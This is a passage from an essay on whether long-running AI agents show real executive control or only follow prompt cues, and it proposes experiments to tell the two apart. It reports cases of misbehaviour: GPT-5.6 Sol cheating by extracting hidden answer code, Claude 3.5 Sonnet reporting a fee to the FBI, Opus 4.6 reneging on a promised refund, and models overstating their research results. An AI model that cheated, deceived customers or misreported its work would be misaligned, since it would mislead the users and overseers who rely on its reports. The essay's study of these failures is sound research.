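Cheating also affects the measure. In June 2026, METR found that the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how cheating attempts were counted. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. If METR had missed this, the run would have counted as a success on a long task, even though the agent broke the task's rules.

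Agents do less well on the work that companies actually give them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) showing that OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that at 80 percent success, horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those measured inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

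Naam's benchmark figures are converted from scores on a general capability index, not horizons that METR measured, so the conversion may explain some of the ratio. Missing context probably also explains some of it, because METR's tasks are self-contained, while a company's own tasks often depend on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. An agent that fails because it lacks this context has not lost control of its goal.

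### Running a simulated business

A time horizon counts successes but doesn't show how a long run goes wrong. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, examines this by having an agent run a simulated vending machine for months, starting with $500. The agent has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. None of these jobs is hard, but a run can use more than 20 million tokens. The agent sees only the recent part of this text, plus whatever it retrieves from its notes.

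The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But every model failed in some runs, often after a small mistake, such as assuming that an order had arrived when it hadn't. The agent then tried to stock products that were not there and kept acting on its mistaken belief instead of checking the delivery. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed, tried to close it, and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

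Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between these breakdowns and the point at which the context window filled up, so running out of context is an unlikely explanation. The pattern looks more like the self-conditioning in the running-total experiments, where models made more errors when the record already contained some. But there were only a few runs per model, and an agent can also go wrong by failing to consult a note it still has.

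Later models run the business far more steadily. In Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year and also starts with $500, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 in early 2026. Its prompt told it to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, and Andon Labs noticed that it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay. Opus 4.6 pursued profit persistently, but nearly every message in the simulation is about sales, prices or money, so the model rarely has to maintain its goal for long without a cue.

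### Two very large proofs

Both of the big formalization projects of 2026 started from a proof that people had already published. The agents had to rewrite it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

The agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem by following a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof and wrote 13 million lines of Lean containing about 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics during the run except the one-line statement of the goal. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally set priorities with messages such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon."

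Several earlier attempts had failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The project succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps all the theorem statements in a graph that links each one to those it depends on. Agents could consult the graph to choose their next task instead of working out the plan from their own history, and Anthropic says this helped with their memory problems.

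The agents did much of the planning and checking themselves. They wrote the intermediate statements, and usually another agent checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. These checks caught several false statements early. On day 3, an agent dropped its planned proof after another agent pointed out a mistake. On day 4, an agent reviewing an estimate that one lemma would take a few days noticed that the proof relied on a theorem the project expected to take months. These are good examples of updating, but Claude itself chose most of the published excerpts, so the excerpts don't show how often the agents missed such problems.

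Axiom Math's project was bigger and had much more human direction. It dealt with the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. The theorem lists the building blocks of finite groups, the mathematical structures that describe symmetry. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

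Accounts differ on who divided up the work. The Chinese outlet Huxiu (2026) says Axiom's AI system split the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. But the project's own site, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), shows the same 108 milestones in "the initial blueprint we gave the agents." The site also lists 31 human contributors.

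| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification of finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the subgoals | Agents, following a published proof | Axiom gave the agents a blueprint with 108 milestones |
| Who gave direction during the run | One researcher, occasionally | A team of engineers and mathematicians |
| Who checked the work | Agents checked the statements, and Lean checked the proofs | Lean checked the proofs, and Axiom consulted group theorists about errors in the published work |

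Lean kept errors from accumulating in both projects. If agents without a checker proved each of 29,500 theorems correctly 99.99 percent of the time, the chance that every proof was right would be 0.9999^29,500, or about 5 percent. With a checker, an agent can try again when a proof fails. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent. Lean also rejects the failed proofs, so later agents don't build on them.

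However, Lean checks whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem is worth proving. Agents that wandered into a neighboring area of number theory could have proved thousands of theorems that brought them no closer to Fermat's. The published proof, the graph and occasional instructions from Peng kept them on task, along with whatever control the models had of their own.

Besides translating the published arguments, the classification project exposed 34 significant problems in them, the most serious in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The repair required a new theorem, and Huxiu reports that the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon helped with it. This shows that the team as a whole could change a plan when a step failed, but it is much weaker evidence that the agents could have done so alone.

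### Research without an automatic check

Agents do much worse when no program can measure their progress. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models overstated these results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

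In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. Most evaluations would miss this kind of failure because, as *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out, they use narrow tasks in which success is easy to verify.

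METR's latest results show a similar split between verifiable tasks and tasks that require more judgment. In November, METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. The same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements and included tasks requiring more judgment. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and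 none met the standard for an employee.

A model might do poor research because it lacks good ideas, even if it can pursue a question steadily for days. To tell whether poor control or a lack of ability is responsible, researchers would have to measure the model's ability on the parts of the task, as Everitt and colleagues did with the block towers. The overstated write-ups in Epoch's study are more relevant to control, because the agents drew conclusions that the results in front of them did not support. But a model could also learn to exaggerate if its training rewarded reports that sounded successful.

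### What a finished project leaves open

The two proofs are strong evidence about the whole system of models, harness and people. Lean's checks rule out a lucky score, and a team that had permanently lost track of its goal could not have finished. The proofs are much weaker evidence about what happened inside the models, because nobody repeated the run with one source of control removed. If the billing agent left settings.py alone for a week while a plan file, a reviewer and the programmer all kept reminding it of the ban, we couldn't tell from the week's record whether it needed any of those reminders.

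*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second Fermat run, which is the nearest thing to a comparison. A team of 1,000 agents reproduced the proof with general tools and a shared database, whereas the original run relied on Prove2Me, so a specialized platform isn't essential. But the second run also used a newer model and far more agents, and a database can hold a plan just as a graph can. The result therefore doesn't show that the models had taken over keeping track of the work.

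Companies also choose which projects to announce. Anthropic says "a number of" its early attempts at Fermat failed but doesn't give a count, and other failed projects may never become public. METR's success rates are less affected by this selection because they include every task and all six attempts.

Even a complete record of the Fermat project would fit the prompt-following explanation fairly well. Whenever agents needed a new job, they could find an up-to-date list of unproved theorems in the graph, and Lean checked each proof. A model that was very good at mathematics but only followed cues in its current text could have done much of this work.

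## Experiments that would separate control from prompt-following

Whether a goal keeps guiding behavior despite competing cues matters more than where the goal came from. Control can therefore be distinguished from prompt-following even though people also act on cues and instructions.

The prompt-following explanation can compete with executive control only if its defenders specify in advance which changes to the cues will make the apparent control disappear. Without such predictions, whenever an agent keeps its goal, they can say after the fact that it was merely responding to a more distant cue.

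### Whose goal it is

Several writers doubt that a language model has goals of its own. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a part. The text at the start of a conversation introduces a helpful assistant, and the model continues as that character would. On this view, the character can have beliefs and goals but the model that produces it has none, so "it is role-play all the way down." The pseudonymous writer janus calls the model a simulator for similar reasons. Astral Codex Ten explains that the model simulates how texts play out, much as physics simulates how events play out. In one of janus's stories, a model gave a poor answer when it was only continuing a text about a question, then a good one when the user asked how a super-smart AI would answer.

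These accounts address who has the goal, but executive control depends on whether the goal governs what the model does next. If a model plays a careful programmer who still respects the ban on settings.py at step fifty, something in its computation has to keep the ban in force, even if the goal belongs only to the character. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether models represent their characters internally. They also concede that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look moot once a role-playing model can send real emails. They were describing models before reinforcement learning training, which heavily shapes current agents.

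Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improvising actor because later conversation can extend or overwrite the original description of the part. This role-play account therefore predicts that apparent control will break down when later text makes a different character more plausible, such as a programmer who cuts corners.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a different approach, the intentional stance, on which we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior, whatever is going on inside. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts this with a tradition in the philosophy of action that treats a reason as an internal state that causes the action. Suppose two billing agents both leave settings.py alone, one because its model keeps track of the ban and the other because its harness repeats the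 ban at every step. Dennett's view allows us to attribute the goal to both systems. On a causal account, we have to ask which part of each system causes it to leave the file alone. That is the question here, so the fifth mark of control requires an internal cause.

Rajcic and Søgaard think nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs toward cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The billing agent's goal might be to leave settings.py alone, to stay out of the other team's way, or to avoid every file that someone has mentioned in a warning. No experiment can rule out every possible description, but researchers can test particular ones in cases where they imply different behavior. If the other team gives up the file and the user says so, an agent trying to stay out of that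 team's way will edit it, and one that avoids files mentioned in warnings will not.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behavior

Dennett's idea can be turned into a number. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare an agent's actions with those of imaginary agents that pursue a given goal at every possible level of competence but are otherwise as random as possible. They pick the imaginary agent that best predicts the real one and ask how much better it predicts than pure chance:

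goal-directedness = average log(predicted probability of the chosen action) − log(1 / number of actions)

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. It goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, so the best-fitting imaginary mouse does too. With natural logarithms, the calculation is:

0.8 × ln(0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2) = −0.50

ln(0.5) = −0.69

−0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

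A mouse that always goes toward the cheese and one that always avoids it both score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, because the score measures how unlikely the pattern is to be an accident. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

Now suppose the billing agent leaves settings.py alone in 80 percent of runs. If researchers define the goal as leaving the file alone, the agent scores 0.19 whether it is obeying the ban or has a trained habit of avoiding settings files. For agents that take instructions, MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the goal depend partly on the instruction. Researchers could tell the agent to leave the file alone in half the runs and to change it in the other half, and define the goal as following the instruction. An agent that never edits the file would then obey in exactly half the runs and score 0, while an agent that obeys 80 percent of the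 time under both instructions would still score 0.19.

Even this version measures only how well the goal predicts behavior in the situations tested. Two nearly identical agents can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations. The score also depends on which outcomes the researchers measure. Any deterministic agent is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would be uninformative. The calculation may require too much computation for complex environments, and MacDermott and colleagues tried it only on a small grid world.

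As the researchers enlarged the target area in that grid, even an agent that reached it optimally scored lower, because more policies would have done well by chance. Similarly, an experiment gives little evidence of control if the agent respects a ban that nothing tempts it to break.

### Six experiments

Each experiment below changes a condition for which executive control and prompt-following predict different results. Researchers have run versions of most of these experiments, but usually one at a time and on different models.

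| What researchers change | Mark of control | Prediction if the model has control | Prediction if it follows cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| They put the goal far back, and nearby text favors another action | Persistence and override | The goal still wins | The nearby text wins unless someone repeats the goal |
| A reliable source goes wrong without notice, but keeps working in a matched copy | Updating | The agent changes course only where the source went wrong | It carries on until a message tells it to change |
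| Another agent's off-goal work replaces the agent's earlier turns | Persistence and override | The agent returns to the goal | It continues the pattern |
| They delete or alter the agent's notes and written reasoning | Persistence | The agent goes back to the original instruction | It does what the altered notes say |
| They reword or disguise the task | Transfer | Behavior follows the meaning | Behavior follows the familiar wording |
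| They swap the internal representation of the goal and leave the text alone | Internal cause | Several kinds of action follow the new goal | Little changes, or only one response does |

**Distant goals and opposing cues.** To test persistence and override together, researchers could write a fifty-step record in which the agent has no reason to touch settings.py until the last error message. They would put the ban on touching the file at step one, at step forty-nine or nowhere, and keep the rest of the record the same. Irrelevant filler, such as the random Wikipedia excerpts that Everitt and colleagues added to one of their block-building tasks, could not replace the error message, because it doesn't make any particular wrong action more attractive.

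Researchers also need to confirm that the model had the goal at all. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". When the researchers later asked for the choice, the answers ranged across all ten. As in the number-guessing games, the model had never made a choice that it could drift from. Once the researchers put a specific secret choice in the context window, the model assigned that option a probability of about 99.9 percent.

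**Silent changes.** Ye's tool test has the right structure because it includes a matched copy in which nothing changes. But its broken tools return a failure message, so a model could learn to switch tools whenever it reads one. A harder version would remove that message. For example, the billing program's test command could keep printing "passed" while the invoices in the output folder start to show wrong totals. An agent with good control should stop trusting the test in that session but keep using it in the matched copy, where the totals stay correct.

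When models took over the simulated investment fund from an agent that had drifted from its original goal, several continued the drift. They may have been imitating the record, or they may have inferred that the user had accepted the change. Researchers could test this by adding a sentence to the record saying that the user has not seen the earlier work and still wants the original goal. If a model continues the drift anyway, inference is a poor explanation.

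Researchers could alter an agent's notes, for example by changing "do not edit settings.py" to "do not edit invoices.py." An agent that relies entirely on its notes will start protecting the wrong file, while one that checks them against the user's first message will notice the conflict. For the test to be fair, that message should say that only the user can change the ban, because otherwise the agent could reasonably take the altered note for a legitimate update.

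A more radical version removes the ban itself. Because the software stores activations for old text, researchers could delete the ban and its activations but keep the activations the model computed over the next forty-nine steps, while the ban was still there. In a comparison run, they would recompute everything from the shortened text, so both runs would contain the same words. If the agent avoids settings.py more often with the old activations, those activations must carry information about the ban that the remaining text does not. Researchers could delete an irrelevant sentence in the same way to check that the deletion itself isn't causing the difference.

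A negative result would be less informative than a positive one, because training does little to make a model keep a copy of something it can reread. Kocakir and Ugurdag call it an open question whether developers can train models to maintain a compact private state without outside help.

Keeping the wording of an instruction nearly the same while changing the right answer is just as useful as the reverse, which is what most tests of transfer do. For example, researchers could write, "The other team no longer owns settings.py, so do not avoid editing it." This sentence has most of the words of a ban but means the opposite. An agent that leaves the file alone after reading this instruction is probably responding to the words rather than their meaning.

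### A worked example with invented numbers

The distant-goal experiment gives a simple measure of control. Researchers take the rate at which the agent acts on the goal under opposing cues and subtract the rate at which it acts the same way without having been given the goal:

effect of the goal = P(leaves the file alone, with ban) − P(leaves the file alone, without ban)

The numbers in the table are invented. They show how often three imaginary agents leave settings.py alone after an error message that points to it.

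| Agent | No ban | Ban at step 1 | Ban repeated at step 49 | Effect of the distant ban | Effect with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Agent A behaves as the control explanation predicts. Agent B follows the ban when it is recent but has nearly stopped following it by step fifty, as the prompt-following explanation predicts. Agent C is as obedient as A, but it rarely edits settings files even without the ban, so its obedience is almost no evidence that the ban affects it. To test C, researchers would need a temptation strong enough to make it edit the file most of the time when nothing forbids it.

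With 200 runs in each condition, the 95 percent confidence interval for Agent A's effect would be about 0.58 to 0.72. For Agent B it would be about −0.02 to 0.12, so its distant ban might have no effect.

### Why a high score still needs an internal test

Agent A's score of 0.65 has at least two explanations. The model may keep the ban active as it works, so that the ban shapes which repairs it considers. Or the ban may have no effect until the error message arrives. The word "settings.py" in that message would then direct attention back to the earlier sentence containing the same word, and the model would follow it. If so, the agent might fail to apply the ban whenever a temptation to break it didn't include the filename.

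Researchers can test part of this through behavior, by having the error message describe the faulty setting without naming the file, or by making the easiest repair a script that rewrites settings.py as a side effect. If Agent A's score fell from 0.65 to 0.10, the matching word probably accounted for most of the original score. If the score stayed high, attention could still be matching on meaning instead of spelling, which only an internal test could detect.

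The internal test would extend the concept swaps that researchers have already done in short prompts to a goal in a long run:

1. Collect many runs in which the user bans edits to settings.py, and matching runs in which the ban is on invoices.py.
2. Find the average difference between the model's activations in the two sets, measured well after the ban and before any error message mentions either file.
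3. Start a new run with the ban on settings.py and exchange the two representations at that point, leaving every word of the text as it was.
4. Show the agent an error message that makes it tempting to edit either file, and record which one it edits.

If the model is carrying the ban forward, it should now edit settings.py and protect invoices.py, contrary to the text. If it looks up the ban only when the error message arrives, an earlier swap should have little effect. The swap must come before the message because a later one could change the agent's behavior in both cases. Swaps of unrelated concepts and random changes of the same size would show whether the result is specific to the ban.

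The swap should also affect more than one kind of action. Afterward, the agent should name invoices.py when asked which file is off limits, and should avoid running scripts that would rewrite it. If only the next edit changes, the swap may have altered the choice of a filename rather than the agent's goal.

A failed swap would be hard to interpret, because a model might represent the ban differently in a debugging session and an email task. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) found that a model's answer stabilizes internally before it appears in the text, even when the answer is wrong. Researchers could read this commitment from the activations within each type of prompt, but a direction found in one type did not carry over to every other type without refitting. Researchers should therefore look for a representation of the ban separately in each task before concluding that it isn't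 there.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such a search can work. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then tested whether a classifier could identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal, so goals have no recognizable signature. But they compared weights across separate networks. A swap uses activations from a single running model, so it doesn't matter whether another model would represent the ban differently.

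The same paper also cites research on mice that poses a bigger problem for the swap. The mice's brain activity tracked how far they had got through a task, without needing to represent the goal explicitly. A billing agent might work similarly, with an internal record of which repairs it has ruled out but nothing that corresponds to the ban. Exchanging one filename for another would then miss the state that was controlling the agent.

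### Whether the tests measure control

A low score can mean that the model misunderstood the task. An earlier study concluded from GPT-3.5's n-back scores that its working memory holds about three items. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) found that weaker models' errors fit a different version of the task, as if a model told to compare each letter with the one two steps back had compared it with a letter at some other distance. Such a model may be updating its memory correctly while doing the wrong task. In the billing experiment, researchers could check for misunderstanding by asking a separate copy of the agent which files it may edit.

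Wording can have a similar effect. De Langis and colleagues made thirty versions of each prompt by combining three paraphrases of the instructions with ten layouts that differed in punctuation, spacing and capital letters. Averaging over versions guards against a lucky phrasing, but the spread is worth reporting too. If Agent A's effect of 0.65 came from 1.0 on half the versions and 0.3 on the other half, the average would hide how much the model depends on how the prompt is written.

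The same researchers argue that a single psychological experiment is weak evidence because its result may depend on peculiarities of the task. They look for converging evidence, which is the same pattern across experiments that work differently. For control, this would be a model that obeys a ban on editing a file stated much earlier, does the same with a ban on emailing a client, and drops a temporary goal on time. Burnell and colleagues also recommend varying the format, such as by mixing multiple-choice and open questions, keeping test items private, and having an independent third party check both the tasks and the results.

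Comparing models with people requires equal conditions, but it isn't always obvious what those are. Burnell and colleagues propose giving both the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. In their early experiments, De Langis and colleagues went further and barred models from reasoning in writing, because the original tasks had made people answer too quickly to deliberate. This compares fast responses fairly, but it would be a poor test of an agent that always reasons in writing when people use it, because a person doing the same work would have hours and could take notes.

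Researchers should also separate what a model can do from what it does without prompting. Everitt and colleagues did this by first measuring each ability on its own. In the invented example, the effect with the reminder shows how well each agent can follow the ban when someone has just repeated it. Agent A keeps 0.65 / 0.70, or 93 percent, of that effect without the reminder, and Agent B keeps 7 percent. The same comparison works for strategies, such as the one in Ye's policy prompt.

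### The difference between usually and always

A model that passes all these tests on average may still fail too often to rely on. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how reliably models answer questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Its 544 questions are grouped into 136 families of four, and each family tests the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools.

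The main score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. Suppose a model tries each question six times and gets 23 of the 24 answers right, for an ordinary accuracy of 96 percent. For the question with one wrong answer, there are 15 ways to pick four of the six tries, and only five of them leave out the wrong answer. The model's score for the family is therefore 5/15, or 33 percent.

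| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Nearly every model got at least one answer right in every family of questions, so a complete lack of ability explains few of the failures. About half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failures had them on only one of their four questions. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question but made few errors on the other three. Testing only one of those three would have made the models look reliable.

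Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 percent of the wrong answers to visual perception, such as miscounting overlapping objects, so most of these errors are not failures of executive control. But in about 8 percent, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after the researchers had changed the riddle's key condition. The model failed to override a habitual response, much like someone who reads the word in a Stroop test instead of naming its color. This still occurs in models from late 2026.

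Written reasoning mostly improved consistency. Raising Claude Sonnet 5.5 from low to maximum reasoning effort increased the share of problems it solved on all 16 attempts from 35 to 68 percent, although at both settings it almost always solved them at least once. The gains were much larger for text and symbols than for vision. Researchers testing control should therefore report how much reasoning the model did, since the same model could look far less dependable at a lower setting.

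We can't tell from the exam whether people are more consistent than models. Four people each answered the original question in each family once, without trying the variants, and were right 91 percent of the time. The selection also favored people, because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of the four had solved and at least one model had failed.

Long-running agents need this kind of consistency more than chatbots do. If the billing agent meets 16 error messages that tempt it to edit settings.py, and independently resists each one 98 percent of the time, it has only about a 72 percent chance of never editing the file. In an experiment with a single error message, the same agent would succeed 98 percent of the time and look almost perfect.
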